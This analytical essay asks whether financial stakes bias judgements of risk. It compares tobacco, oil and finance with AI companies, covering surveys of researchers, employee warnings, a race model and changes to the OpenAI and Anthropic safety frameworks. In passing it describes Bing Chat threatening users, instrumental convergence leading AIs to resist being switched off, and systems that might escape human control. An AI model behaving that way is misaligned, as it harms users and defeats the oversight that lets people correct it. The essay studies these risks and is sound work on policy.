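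The complaint about activists has some basis. Supran and Oreskes have given expert input to lawsuits against oil companies and supported campaigns to sell off oil shares, and the record of the 2023 study lists the Rockefeller Family Fund as one of its funders. But the researchers disclosed their part in the lawsuits and campaigns, and anyone can repeat their comparison using public documents and measured temperatures. The New York case was about what Exxon told investors about its planning for the cost of future climate rules, so it didn't settle whether the company misled the public about the science. The Union of Concerned Scientists, a campaigning group, calls Exxon's use of the case misdirection.

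Exxon's list of publications is good evidence against the claim that it hid its research. It doesn't explain why successive chief executives told the public that climate models were worthless when the company's own models were working well. The best defence is that the executives sincerely distrusted the models. Lee Raymond, who ran the company until the end of 2005, brought up sunspots and the wobble of the Earth in a television interview that year. He may have believed what he said, since someone running an oil company would want warming to have a natural cause. The company knew more than it said, but the evidence that any particular executive was lying is weaker than in the tobacco case, where people wrote down that they were selling doubt.

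### Derivatives and mortgages

Financial derivatives are contracts whose value depends on something else, such as an interest rate or whether a borrower repays a loan. In the 1990s banks traded huge quantities of them privately, and no regulator could see who owed what to whom. The fight over derivatives began in May 1998, when Brooksley Born, who chaired the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, a federal regulator, published a paper that requested information on whether the market needed more oversight but proposed no rules. The same day, Treasury Secretary Robert Rubin, Federal Reserve chairman Alan Greenspan and Securities and Exchange Commission chairman Arthur Levitt jointly announced "grave concerns" about her action.

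The best argument Born's opponents had was that the law required futures contracts to trade on exchanges, so if her agency hinted that private derivatives were futures, courts might refuse to enforce contracts worth trillions of dollars. They also thought that large banks could look after themselves and that regulation would drive the business to London. In September, Long-Term Capital Management, a hedge fund with enormous derivative positions, nearly collapsed, and the Federal Reserve had to bring together a group of banks to rescue it. Congress still temporarily barred Born's agency from making new rules. In December 2000 it passed the Commodity Futures Modernization Act, which exempted most private derivatives from federal regulation and overrode state gambling laws that might have applied to them.

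By 2008 the insurance company AIG had sold derivatives that promised to cover losses on mortgage securities, but it didn't have the money to pay if many of those securities failed at once. The government committed more than $180 billion to rescue it. In 2011 the commission Congress set up to investigate the crisis concluded that the 2000 law had been a key turning point, though four of its ten members dissented from its report.

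Born's opponents seem to have believed what they said. Greenspan told Congress in October 2008 that he was in "shocked disbelief" because lenders' self-interest had not protected their shareholders. He and his colleagues had no personal stake in derivatives comparable to a bank's, though Rubin joined Citigroup the year after the dispute. They kept to their theory about markets even when the near-collapse of a hedge fund gave them a reason to doubt it. Cheng and colleagues found that mortgage bankers bought more expensive homes during the housing bubble, which also suggests that people inside the industry expected prices to hold up.

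The industry's lobbying was harmful even though it was sincere. *A Fistful of Dollars* (2011), by the International Monetary Fund economists Deniz Igan, Prachi Mishra and Thierry Tressel, matched lenders' lobbying reports with data on their mortgages. Between 2000 and 2007, lenders that lobbied harder on mortgage lending and securitization made larger loans relative to borrowers' incomes. Their lending also grew faster, as did the share of their loans that they sold. In 2008, more borrowers fell behind on their payments in areas where these lenders had grown fastest. The lenders' shares did unusually badly when the investment bank Lehman Brothers collapsed, and unusually well when the government announced a bailout.

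These are correlations, and they fit more than one explanation. The lenders may have known that their loans were dangerous and expected the government to rescue them at taxpayers' expense. They may have cared only about the next few years' profits. Or the most optimistic lenders may have both lent more and lobbied more, because they sincerely thought the proposed rules were pointless. Their shares rose at news of the bailout, which shows that investors expected it to help the lenders, but not what the lenders themselves had expected years before. Under any of these explanations, a legislator who listened only to the lenders would have received bad advice.

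### Is asking for more evidence a delaying tactic?

In the tobacco, oil and finance debates, people who stood to lose from regulation told governments to wait. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell argue in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) that calls for "evidence-based" AI policy can also delay regulation. They quote passages from three debates with the subject blanked out and invite readers to guess which is about AI.

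During a debate about tobacco in 1965, a cancer doctor told Congress, "We should take no action unless it can be supported by reasonably positive evidence". In a 1990 paper on global warming, the physicist Fred Singer called the science "too uncertain to justify drastic action at this time". In 2024, Representative Zoe Lofgren and other members of Congress sent Governor Newsom a letter opposing SB 1047, a California AI bill. They complained of a "misplaced emphasis on hypothetical risks" and said that current evidence did not justify the precaution.

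The similarity between the passages is weak evidence about whether AI is dangerous, because Casper and colleagues took their historical examples from debates in which the doubters turned out to be wrong. People also ask for better evidence when they are right. About 14 percent of the peer-reviewed climate literature between 1965 and 1977 predicted cooling, according to a count that Supran and colleagues cite. A politician who wanted more evidence before preparing for an ice age would have sounded just like Singer and would have been correct. Lofgren and her colleagues also weren't an AI company, and Casper and colleagues warn against treating everyone who asks for evidence as one camp.

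Their main argument, which is better than the quotations, is that the evidence on AI's dangers is skewed because much of it belongs to companies, which choose what to release. When Microsoft's chatbot Bing Chat began threatening users in 2023, the company fixed the problem but never published a report on what had gone wrong. Some harms are also hard to measure in a laboratory, and others give no sign until they happen. The space shuttle Challenger, for example, flew nine successful missions before it exploded on the tenth. A government that waits for evidence may therefore wait indefinitely, because the companies that could supply it aren't required to.

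Casper and colleagues conclude that ignorance is a reason to pass some rules sooner. They distinguish substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do with their systems, much as a food regulator might ban an ingredient, from process regulation, which limits how they go about it, much as a food regulator might require nutrition labels. They accept that poor understanding can justify postponing a ban, but it can't justify postponing rules that would improve understanding, such as requirements to register large models, report serious incidents, let outsiders assess the risks, and protect whistle-blowers.

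Lawyers commonly advise companies not to put dangers in writing, because an engineer's email can later lose them a lawsuit. An AI developer that follows this advice might leave no record as damning as the tobacco industry's memo about doubt for anyone to find in 40 years. A rule requiring written risk assessments would create a record that a court could check against what the company told the public.

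Casper and colleagues call the downside of registering models practically negligible, which seems hasty. A company with 30 employees would notice the extra work more than Google would, and developers could overwhelm a regulator with reports that reveal nothing. They answer concerns about the burden by saying that the biggest developers have already promised to do much of this voluntarily. That is a good reason to bind those companies, but it shows little about how much the rules would burden smaller ones.

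### When it makes sense to wait

Stanford researcher Rishi Bommasani and 16 co-authors made the best-known case for waiting in *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* (2024). They want a high standard of evidence for "highly committal policy", meaning rules that would be costly or hard to reverse, which is a narrower claim than their critics sometimes suggest. Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor go further in *AI Snake Oil* (2024). They argue that estimates of the probability of catastrophe from human-level AI aren't meaningful, because there are no past cases to check them against, and that policymakers should not act on them.

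The strongest form of this argument is that mistaken rules can do harm. A rule aimed at the wrong danger could delay useful medicines or entrench the largest developers while leaving the real danger untouched. If nobody knows whether the chance of catastrophe is one in ten or one in a million, people can justify almost any restriction by picking a high enough probability.

An example with invented figures shows when waiting is better. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that an AI system is dangerous, in which case it will do harm worth 200 unless a rule costing 10 prevents it. Passing the rule now is better than never passing it, since it avoids an expected loss of 20. But if research will show within a year whether the system is dangerous, and the system can do no harm before then, waiting is better still. The government will need the rule only if the danger is real, so the expected cost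 of waiting is 10 percent of 10, or 1.

The answer changes if half of the harm would happen during that year. Waiting would then cost 110 if the danger is real (100 in harm and 10 for the rule), which gives an expected cost of 11. Passing the rule immediately costs 10, which is slightly better. If the year's research won't settle anything, waiting has no advantage. So the dispute depends heavily on whether the evidence would arrive before the harm, and on whether anyone would be collecting it. A cheap reporting requirement helps with both, so someone can reasonably want to delay a ban but not a reporting requirement.

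Casper and colleagues also object to who was asking for the evidence. They found that five of the 17 co-authors of the 2024 article had commercial affiliations that it didn't disclose. One was a vice-president of AI research at Meta, and others had co-founded AI or data companies. A later note said that several had unlisted affiliations, but not which. Readers deserved to know about these conflicts of interest, but the conflicts don't make the argument wrong. Narayanan and Kapoor, who weren't among the five, reached a more sceptical conclusion.

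People's response to new evidence can show whether they asked for it honestly or to stall. The tobacco companies never named a result that would satisfy them. Casper and colleagues think the 2024 article came close to the same fault, because its four milestones for research and policy are so vague that existing work had arguably already met them.

But several of its co-authors then worked on the California report of June 2025, with Bommasani as one of the two lead writers. Fei-Fei Li, one of the five whose business ties Casper and colleagues criticised, co-led the project. The group concluded that, even since their March draft, evidence had grown that AI could help novices obtain biological and other weapons and that systems might evade human control. They recommended public disclosure, testing by outsiders and protection for whistle-blowers. After asking for evidence, these people supported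 rules that would produce more of it, which the tobacco companies never did.

### How far the comparison goes

In the California report, Bommasani and colleagues use the tobacco and energy cases mainly to argue that companies should have to disclose what they know and that someone else should check it. They argue that disclosure alone wouldn't have been enough in the tobacco case, because the companies could still have confused the public about the evidence. They conclude from the energy case that governments should take models and simulations seriously before the harm appears. They say they aren't suggesting that AI companies share the motives of the tobacco and oil companies.

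AI resembles the oil case only in part. Exxon's scientists were working with well-understood physics and could state a margin of error that excluded zero warming. No AI developer can make a comparable calculation of the chance that a future model will escape human control. The comparison is closer for current models, because developers can test whether a model helps people work with dangerous viruses or break into computers, and they see the results before anyone else does.

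Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told Anderson Cooper on CBS's *60 Minutes* in November 2025 that AI companies had to be open about the dangers of AI. Otherwise, he said, they could end up like the cigarette or opioid companies, which knew about dangers but didn't talk about them or prevent them. He was defending Anthropic's practice of publishing troubling results from its own tests.

The most obvious difference between the industries is that the heads of several AI companies have said publicly that their products could cause a catastrophe, while tobacco chief executives in the 1950s did not warn that cigarettes might kill their customers. In *Smokescreen*, Hiscott (2025) finds the tobacco parallel otherwise informative but treats this difference as a limit to it, though she adds that the AI companies' warnings may not be altruistic. A company that talks freely about extinction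 could still keep quiet about a smaller harm for which it might soon be sued. Anyone looking for strategic denial in AI should therefore compare companies' private and public statements on each danger separately, especially where an admission would be expensive.

The evidence of harm also differs. When the tobacco executives met at the Plaza, smokers were already dying of lung cancer, and researchers could count the deaths. The worst harms that people fear from AI, such as an engineered pandemic or a permanent loss of human control, have not happened, but others have. In 2025, an international scientific review that Bommasani and colleagues rely on found clear evidence of AI-assisted scams, fake intimate images, biased decisions and violations of privacy. A company that disputed those harms would look more like a tobacco company than one that disputed a forecast of extinction would.

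Tobacco companies also had to manufacture much of the controversy about smoking, whereas experts on AI do disagree about its risks. The same review found that some think the most serious risks are decades away, while others think they could cause harm on a huge scale within a few years or even months. This disagreement makes sincere doubt more plausible in an AI executive than it was in a tobacco executive by the 1960s. It also makes insincere doubt easier to hide, because an executive who privately expects disaster can quote respectable scientists who don't.

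Finally, governments want what AI companies are selling. They had mixed feelings about cigarettes, which brought in taxes but made people ill and offered no military advantage. They wanted oil much more, and in 1998 some of the most powerful officials in Washington defended the derivatives market against a colleague, partly because they feared losing the business to London. Supporters of AI make a similar argument about China. Finance may therefore be a more useful warning than tobacco, because the banks in 1998 were dealing with officials who already agreed with them, while tobacco companies had to keep persuading governments that had reasons to act against smoking.

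## Do people who profit from AI think it less dangerous?

If money distorts judgement about AI, people with more money at stake should on average rate its dangers lower than similar people with less at stake. Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, predicted roughly this in *AI Risk Skepticism* (2021). He argued that people whose careers, funding and stock options depend on the unobstructed development of AI find it very difficult to accept that their product may be unsafe, and compared them to tobacco and oil companies.

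His list of stakes also includes reputation and prestige, which matter to professors of AI too. So comparing people at companies with people at universities means comparing groups with larger and smaller stakes. If the two groups gave the same answer, both could still be biased.

### Surveys of researchers

AI Impacts, a Berkeley research group, surveyed AI researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, according to its *FAQ*. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) describe the 2023 survey in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. They emailed people who had published the year before in six leading AI conferences and journals, offered them $50 each, and received 2,778 responses, about 15 percent of the working addresses. The broadest question on extinction was how likely future AI advances were to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The median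 answer was 5 percent, but the mean was 16.2 percent because a minority gave very high numbers.

Industry and academic researchers both gave a median of 5 percent. Those who took their first degree in Asia gave a median of 10 percent, compared with 5 percent for those from North America or Europe, so the medians varied more with region of study than with sector.

Grace and colleagues also asked respondents to assume that machines will one day do every task better and more cheaply than people, and to say how good or bad the long-run result would be. Industry researchers gave an extremely good outcome a slightly higher median probability than academics did (12.75 percent versus 10 percent), but both groups gave an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, a median of 5 percent.

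This counts against a large effect of money on belief, because wishful thinking should easily sway estimates that depend so much on how the question is asked. Grace and colleagues cite an experiment in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by a factor of nearly a million depending on the wording. In their own survey, respondents asked about extinction through loss of control over AI gave a median estimate of 10 percent, twice the figure for extinction from AI advances in general, although loss of control is only one of the ways it could happen.

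The survey could still miss a real difference, because people tend to answer in round numbers and two groups with the same median can give very different answers. Suppose that in each of two groups of 100 people, 45 say 1 percent and 10 say 5 percent. The other 45 say 10 percent in one group and 50 percent in the other. Both medians are 5 percent, but the means are about 5 and 23 percent.

"Industry" also includes anyone who worked at a company and had published a paper. Most of these people don't run a frontier developer or own much of one, so they poorly represent executives whose wealth depends on a share price.

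Grace and colleagues looked up random samples of people who had and hadn't responded to the survey, and found that those in industry were only 61 percent as likely to respond as the average, or about 9 in every 100. The invitation described the subject vaguely, as the future of AI progress, so recipients had little reason to accept or refuse because of their views on extinction. Some may have guessed the subject, though, because the emails linked to earlier surveys. The survey's sponsor wasn't neutral, since Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for it, also funds work on AI risk.

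AI Impacts collected the next round of answers in December 2024 and published them in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that the median on the broad extinction question doubled to 10 percent. The mean rose only from 16.2 to 18.3 percent, so opinion probably shifted less than the doubling suggests. The response rate fell to 10 percent, and the analysis covered 1,580 people. Researchers at frontier companies have the largest stakes, but AI Impacts thinks they are probably underrepresented because their companies publish less and less at the conferences from which it draws its sample.

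Many researchers who take the danger seriously don't want to slow down. Across three versions of the extinction question combined, 51 percent of respondents put the risk at 10 percent or more. When asked which pace of global progress would make them most optimistic, 34 percent chose a faster one, 29 percent the current one and 34 percent a slower one. Since 63 percent chose the current pace or a faster one, at least 14 percent must have done so while putting the risk at 10 percent or more. They differ from the people who want to slow down in their tolerance for risk or in their view of what slowing down would achieve, which a question about the size of the danger doesn't measure.

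Opinion may have changed since. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a newer survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. The earlier question was which pace would make people most optimistic, so the two results can't be compared to measure the change.

### Inside the frontier companies

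For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025. Seven worked at frontier developers, whose staff have the most to gain from AI, and four had left such companies. The interviews were about AI systems that could do AI research themselves and might then improve faster and faster with little human involvement. Twenty of the 25 researchers called this one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI.

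The staff of frontier companies took the possibility more seriously than the academics did, contrary to the simple prediction. All of them had thought about it, and they said they discussed it regularly at work with their leaders' encouragement. The academics had often given it little thought and were more sceptical of explosive growth.

Academics explained their views by saying that AI had disappointed people for decades and that peer review rewards criticism. One said that anyone who raised the subject at a university risked being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot", and a company researcher thought academics feared losing their funding. Company researchers said they based their own views on watching the technology improve at first hand and seeing earlier objections fail. Sceptics replied that companies depend on investors and so have a reason to exaggerate what their systems will do.

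If academics stay quiet to protect their reputations and grants, this fits Yampolskiy's longer list of stakes, but it means the academics are the biased ones. Some company researchers also mentioned a selection effect, in which "deep believers" leave universities for frontier developers.

However, people can take powerful AI seriously without expecting disaster. An AI company is worth more if AI becomes powerful and stays controllable, so its shareholders have a reason to believe that both will happen. A professor might think there is a 20 percent chance that AI becomes powerful enough to threaten humanity and a 25 percent chance that it would then cause a catastrophe. A company researcher might put those chances at 50 percent and 10 percent. Both would put the overall risk at 5 percent, even if money has influenced both of the company researcher's estimates.

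The AI Impacts survey partly tests this, because respondents to one question had to assume that extremely capable AI will exist. Industry and academic researchers still gave the same median probability of an extremely bad outcome. That makes offsetting biases less likely among ordinary industry researchers, but doesn't rule them out among staff with large shareholdings at frontier developers.

The study by Field and colleagues can't settle this question either. Only 25 of the 182 people they invited agreed to take part. Ten of them came through other participants' recommendations or contacts at a training programme for AI safety researchers, which probably brought in people who were already interested in the dangers of AI.

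### Do doubters know the arguments?

People may also doubt the danger because they haven't come across the arguments for it. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 people with experience in machine learning and found that the least concerned were also the least familiar with ideas from AI safety research. For example, 63 percent had never heard of instrumental convergence or had only heard the name. Instrumental convergence is the idea that AI systems with very different final goals would tend to pursue the same intermediate ones, such as preventing people from switching them off.

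Field also had respondents rate their agreement with several statements on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The average scores differed by profession:

| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
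| Safety work often slows progress and wastes time | 2.14 | 2.29 | 1.86 |

People in industry were somewhat more inclined than academics to call the risks overstated, as the simple prediction implies. But they were also the least inclined to call safety work a waste of time. About 16 percent of the sample, at most 18 people, worked in industry. With groups of this size, chance would often produce a gap of 0.3 points between industry and academics. The gap between safety researchers and everyone else is much larger.

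Familiarity could explain that gap, and also why frontier staff, who talk about these ideas at work, took them more seriously than academics did. But the effect could also run the other way, since someone who is already worried about AI will read more about its dangers. Grace and colleagues found that people who had thought a lot about the question gave a median extinction risk of 9 percent, compared with 5 percent for those who had thought little about it, and they made the same reservation about a similar result. Some of the terms Field tested, such as "coherent extrapolated volition", are also jargon that a person could fail to recognise while still understanding the danger.

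Familiarity doesn't entirely replace financial interest as an explanation either. An engineer with a lot of stock might avoid reading arguments that would make her uneasy about it. Her ignorance would then be a result of her stake. Safety researchers have the opposite stake, because their jobs depend on the danger being real. Most of those in Field's sample came from a single safety fellowship. Yampolskiy, who warned of other people's conflicts of interest, is a safety researcher himself and puts the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe at 99 percent.

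### Warnings from people with something to lose

Some AI company employees have given alarming estimates of the risk under their own names rather than in anonymous surveys. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reports that Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies the dangers of AI, published interviews with 12 current and former staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put the risk of human extinction at 10 percent or more. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at both OpenAI and DeepMind, compared it to a coin toss. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, put it at more than 10 percent within a decade, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026).

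These people show that someone can work for a frontier developer and still rate the danger very high, but not how common that is. Palisade found its interviewees through its own contacts and acknowledges that members of safety teams are overrepresented. One interviewee, Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind, told viewers to be suspicious of her because a lab pays her.

Nanda said he would leave if he didn't believe that his work reduced the risk. A stake in the company could distort that belief rather than the estimate of the risk itself. An employee who believes there is a 10 percent chance of extinction can keep his job and his shares with a clear conscience if he thinks the company is safer with him there. He may well be right, but if he were wrong, a survey that measures only the estimated probability of extinction would not detect the bias.

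Resigning is stronger evidence of sincerity, particularly if it costs the employee money. Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years training models at OpenAI and Anthropic, left Anthropic in September 2026, accusing both companies of gambling with people's lives. NDTV reported that he left before his equity had vested, which meant giving up the shares he had been earning. Someone trying to advertise Anthropic's products would be unlikely to give up Anthropic stock to do it. But he was 27 and had skills that other employers would pay for, so he risked less than an older colleague with a narrower career might have. His sacrifice is also better evidence that he was sincere than that his estimate of the danger was accurate.

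Coxon also described what he had heard inside the companies. According to IBTimes Australia's *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*, he wrote that executives "couch their phrasing in the press to sound sensible" but express fear in private. That would be a mild form of strategic denial, but this is only one former employee's account. He added that many people at OpenAI had not fully taken in the stakes, whereas people at Anthropic understood them but were trapped in a race.

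More than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier" in July 2026, two months before Anthropic's Dario Amodei published his own call to slow down, so they weren't simply following his essay. Signing a letter is a much smaller sacrifice than resigning, and it becomes safer as more people sign. But the number of signatures is large enough to show that concern extends well beyond a few people who quit. We can't infer from the letter what the average employee believes, because those who didn't sign may have disagreed, feared for their jobs or just disliked open letters.

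For years, former OpenAI staff had more doubts than their public warnings showed. Before May 2024 the company asked departing employees to sign agreements not to criticise it, and those who refused risked losing equity that had already vested. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left that spring, refused. He told the New York Times that he had been prepared to lose all his equity, which he said was worth about $1.7 million and made up most of what he owned. After Vox revealed the agreements, OpenAI said that it would not take back anyone's vested equity and released most former employees from the promise. Two months later Anthropic acknowledged that some of its severance agreements had also barred criticism, though it had not tied them to vested equity, and said that it would stop using such clauses.

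Since January 2026, a California law, SB 53, has also protected certain safety staff who report catastrophic dangers to the authorities. Former employees still face ordinary pressures, since they may own shares in the company, have friends there or want to work in the industry again.

### What companies tell investors and legislators

A company's statements to investors are a useful check on what it tells legislators, because the penalties differ. Investors can sue over a prospectus that leaves out an important danger. An executive who plays down the same danger before a committee, by stressing doubts he doesn't hold, is unlikely to be punished. A company engaged in strategic denial is therefore likely to be franker with investors than with legislators.

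Anthropic doesn't fit that pattern, because it has warned both legislators and investors. In July 2023, Amodei testified to the US Senate that within two or three years AI might enable many more people to carry out large-scale biological attacks. Anthropic's 2026 prospectus warned investors, less specifically, that its more advanced models could increase the risk of harm. These statements are only roughly comparable, since they were three years apart and only the first was about a particular weapon. The comparison would be worth repeating for OpenAI when that company goes public.

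### Bias or selection?

Money could affect employees' estimates even though the medians in the AI Impacts survey were equal. As in the earlier example of the careful company, selection and owning shares could push the estimates in opposite directions and cancel out. Strategic denial is a less likely explanation, because respondents had little reason to lie in an anonymous survey.

The interviews and resignations give some direct evidence that beliefs about AI affect who works at frontier companies. People who believe in very powerful AI are joining, while some of those most worried about it are leaving. These accounts don't show whether current staff are more or less worried than they would be if nobody had joined or left for such reasons.

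AI Impacts would have to follow the same people from one survey to the next to tell whether a financial stake in AI makes people think it less dangerous, or whether people who already think so are more likely to acquire a stake. It could also ask them whether they own shares in an AI company. Because the frontier companies are publishing less, it would need to find their staff through something other than conference papers.

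## Do developers keep safety promises that become expensive?

A company can believe that AI may cause a catastrophe and keep building it without lying or fooling itself. Its executives might put the chance of catastrophe at 20 percent if they continue and 19 percent if they stop, because their rivals would carry on without them. By stopping, they would give up everything they hoped to earn and make the world only slightly safer. If they also think they are more careful than their rivals, they may decide that stopping would make it more dangerous. An employee may stay for a similar reason, thinking the company is safer with him there.

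A promise made in advance should stop executives from reasoning this way. But a promise that is easy to keep reveals little about the company, so the cases worth studying are those where keeping it would mean losing money or time.

### Trading safety for speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a small mathematical model in which several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a level of skill, c, and chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster, whatever precautions the losers took.

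A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. If e is 0, the team doesn't care who wins, and if e is 1, it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose enmity is 1 and two teams know each other's skill. The leader's skill is 0.9 and the other team's is 0.7. The second team gets nothing if the leader wins, so it will give up almost any amount of safety to overtake. If it took no precautions, it would score 0.7. The leader has to match that score to avoid being overtaken, so its safety level can be no higher than 0.2. It has no reason to go lower, because it is already winning and would only add danger. The chance of disaster is therefore 80 percent. If the leader's skill advantage were 0.5 instead of 0.2, its safety level could be 0.5, and the chance of disaster would be 50 percent.

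The leader can be more cautious when the teams are less hostile to each other. If enmity is 0.5, losing is worth half the leader's safety level to the second team, because it benefits somewhat from the leader's success. To overtake a leader who is ahead by 0.2, the second team must set its own safety at least 0.2 below the leader's. This is worthwhile only if the leader's safety is above 0.4. At 0.5, for example, overtaking is worth almost 0.3 to the second team and losing is worth 0.25. The leader can therefore raise its safety to 0.4, which lowers the chance of disaster to 60 percent. In general, the winner's safety level is its lead divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1.

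Nobody knows beforehand how large the lead will be, so Armstrong and colleagues average over the possibilities. If each team's skill is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| | Teams know nobody's skill | Teams know only their own | Teams know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, enmity 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 teams, enmity 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
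| 2 teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 teams, enmity 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

Lower enmity reduces the danger in every column, and extra teams increase it. The danger also falls if skill matters more relative to recklessness. If skill could range up to 2 instead of 1, two fully hostile teams that knew neither team's skill would take every precaution. When skill matters that much and each team knows only its own, adding teams can make the race safer, because the winner will probably be a strong team that doesn't need to take risks.

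Surprisingly, teams are safest when none of them knows any team's capability, including its own. A team that knows it is weak has a reason to take more risk, and teams that know they are evenly matched have a reason to cut safety to get ahead of each other. AI companies publish test scores with their new models, so they are probably closest to the last column. But secrecy can undermine the trust that an agreement needs, as Armstrong and colleagues point out, so it isn't an easy remedy.

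These percentages aren't forecasts, and the model's assumptions are open to dispute. An enmity of 1 means that a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. If the disaster is human extinction, few executives can feel that way, since they would die too. With an enmity of 0.2, a lead of 0.2 would be enough for complete safety. The model also assumes that the first powerful AI decides the race for good, whereas AI companies have so far kept overtaking one another. It leaves out regulators and courts. Precautions may not always slow a team down, either. A company would struggle to sell an agent that attacked its customers, for example, and a comment on *AI arms race*, a page on the online forum LessWrong, suggests that developers may need some kinds of safety for their systems to be effective in the real world.

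The model also assumes that every team knows exactly how much danger it is creating, though real executives may not. But this assumption strengthens the model's conclusion that a race can be deadly even if nobody in it is biased or dishonest.

Some developers talk like the teams in the model. Elon Musk once warned that AI was far more dangerous than nuclear weapons, and later founded an AI company. In 2025 he said that AI was "happening whether I do it or not", and that he would rather be a participant than a spectator. *Making Sense of the Death Race*, a companion to the book on superhuman AI *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, quotes him but doubts that this reasoning explains most developers' behavior. It suggests instead that engineers get used to enormous risks, become attached to untested solutions, and recite probabilities without feeling what they mean. Anthropic's Dario Amodei,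 for instance, has put the chance of a civilization-scale catastrophe at 10 to 25 percent, while bridge engineers aim for less than a 1 in 100,000 chance of serious failure over 50 years.

Much of this is guesswork about what other people think, as the writers admit, but it suggests a test. Companies that really feel trapped in a race should gladly slow down when their rivals do, while companies too attached to their own solutions would keep rushing.

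### OpenAI's exception for careless rivals

OpenAI's written rules for catastrophic risks have changed as its models have improved. The *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) allowed the company to release a model only if it rated the risk, after safeguards, as medium or lower, and to keep developing one only if it rated the risk as high or lower.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which replaced those rules in April, has two levels of dangerous ability. Before releasing a model at the High level, OpenAI must have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, defined as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A Critical model also needs safeguards during development, and OpenAI must halt development until it has specified them.

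The 2025 version also lets OpenAI lower its own requirements if another developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards and OpenAI can "rigorously confirm" this. OpenAI must first judge that doing so won't meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change, stay more protective than the other developer, and share information to support its claim that it is more protective. OpenAI reasons that a rival's unprotected system raises the danger for everyone and limits how much OpenAI's own safeguards can reduce it.

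A rival's unsafe model is a good reason to relax safeguards against some dangers but not others. If a terrorist can already get help with a virus from a rival's model, OpenAI's refusal to help him may protect nobody. But every system that could escape human control is a separate danger. If two companies each build a system with a 5 percent chance of escaping, the chance that at least one escapes is almost 10 percent, assuming the two are independent. Under an honest reading of its own conditions, OpenAI could therefore relax some safeguards against misuse but hardly any against loss of control.

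Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause and cited Max Tegmark, head of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with existential risks. The clause could let the least careful developer set the standard for the rest. If a rival's safeguards rated 2 out of 10, OpenAI could drop its own from 8 to 3 and still be more protective. OpenAI's promise not to increase the overall risk is supposed to prevent this, but its own leadership decides whether it has kept that promise. However, OpenAI has to announce any use of the clause, so outsiders can watch for it.

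Competition doesn't explain every change OpenAI made in the same revision. The company also stopped tracking persuasion as a catastrophic risk, arguing that persuasion needs solutions across society and doesn't fit the definition of severe harm. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, found this unconvincing, arguing that OpenAI still has to respond even if society must too. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* also noted recent reports that OpenAI had cut the time it spent on safety reviews. But the new text was not weaker throughout, since it made AI that can improve itself a separate category, with a halt at the Critical level.

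### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic's promise was stricter. In its original policy of September 2023, the company wrote that its system of safety levels "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if it couldn't keep up with its own safety procedures (quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*). Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still described this as a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without measures that kept the risks acceptable.

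Anthropic rewrote its *Responsible Scaling Policy* in February 2026. The new version separates what the company plans to do regardless of others from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic writes that it "cannot commit to following" the second, more demanding list "unilaterally".

The company still promises to delay development in two situations, both involving models that could compress two years of AI progress into one. If it is clearly ahead of everyone, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, but only as long as it believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that all its competitors at that level have contained the risk, it will delay as long as it needs to do the same. It makes no promise to delay when a careless rival is close behind, which is when it would lose the most by pausing. The leader in Armstrong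 and colleagues' model behaves in much the same way, slowing down for safety only until it has used up its lead.

Anthropic (2026) gives several reasons for the change. The company's models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer show that the risk was low, but the results didn't prove that the risk was high either. The US government had shifted its focus towards competitiveness and growth. The most demanding safeguards might also be impossible for one company to build, since researchers at RAND, a policy institute, had called the strongest level of security against theft "currently not possible".

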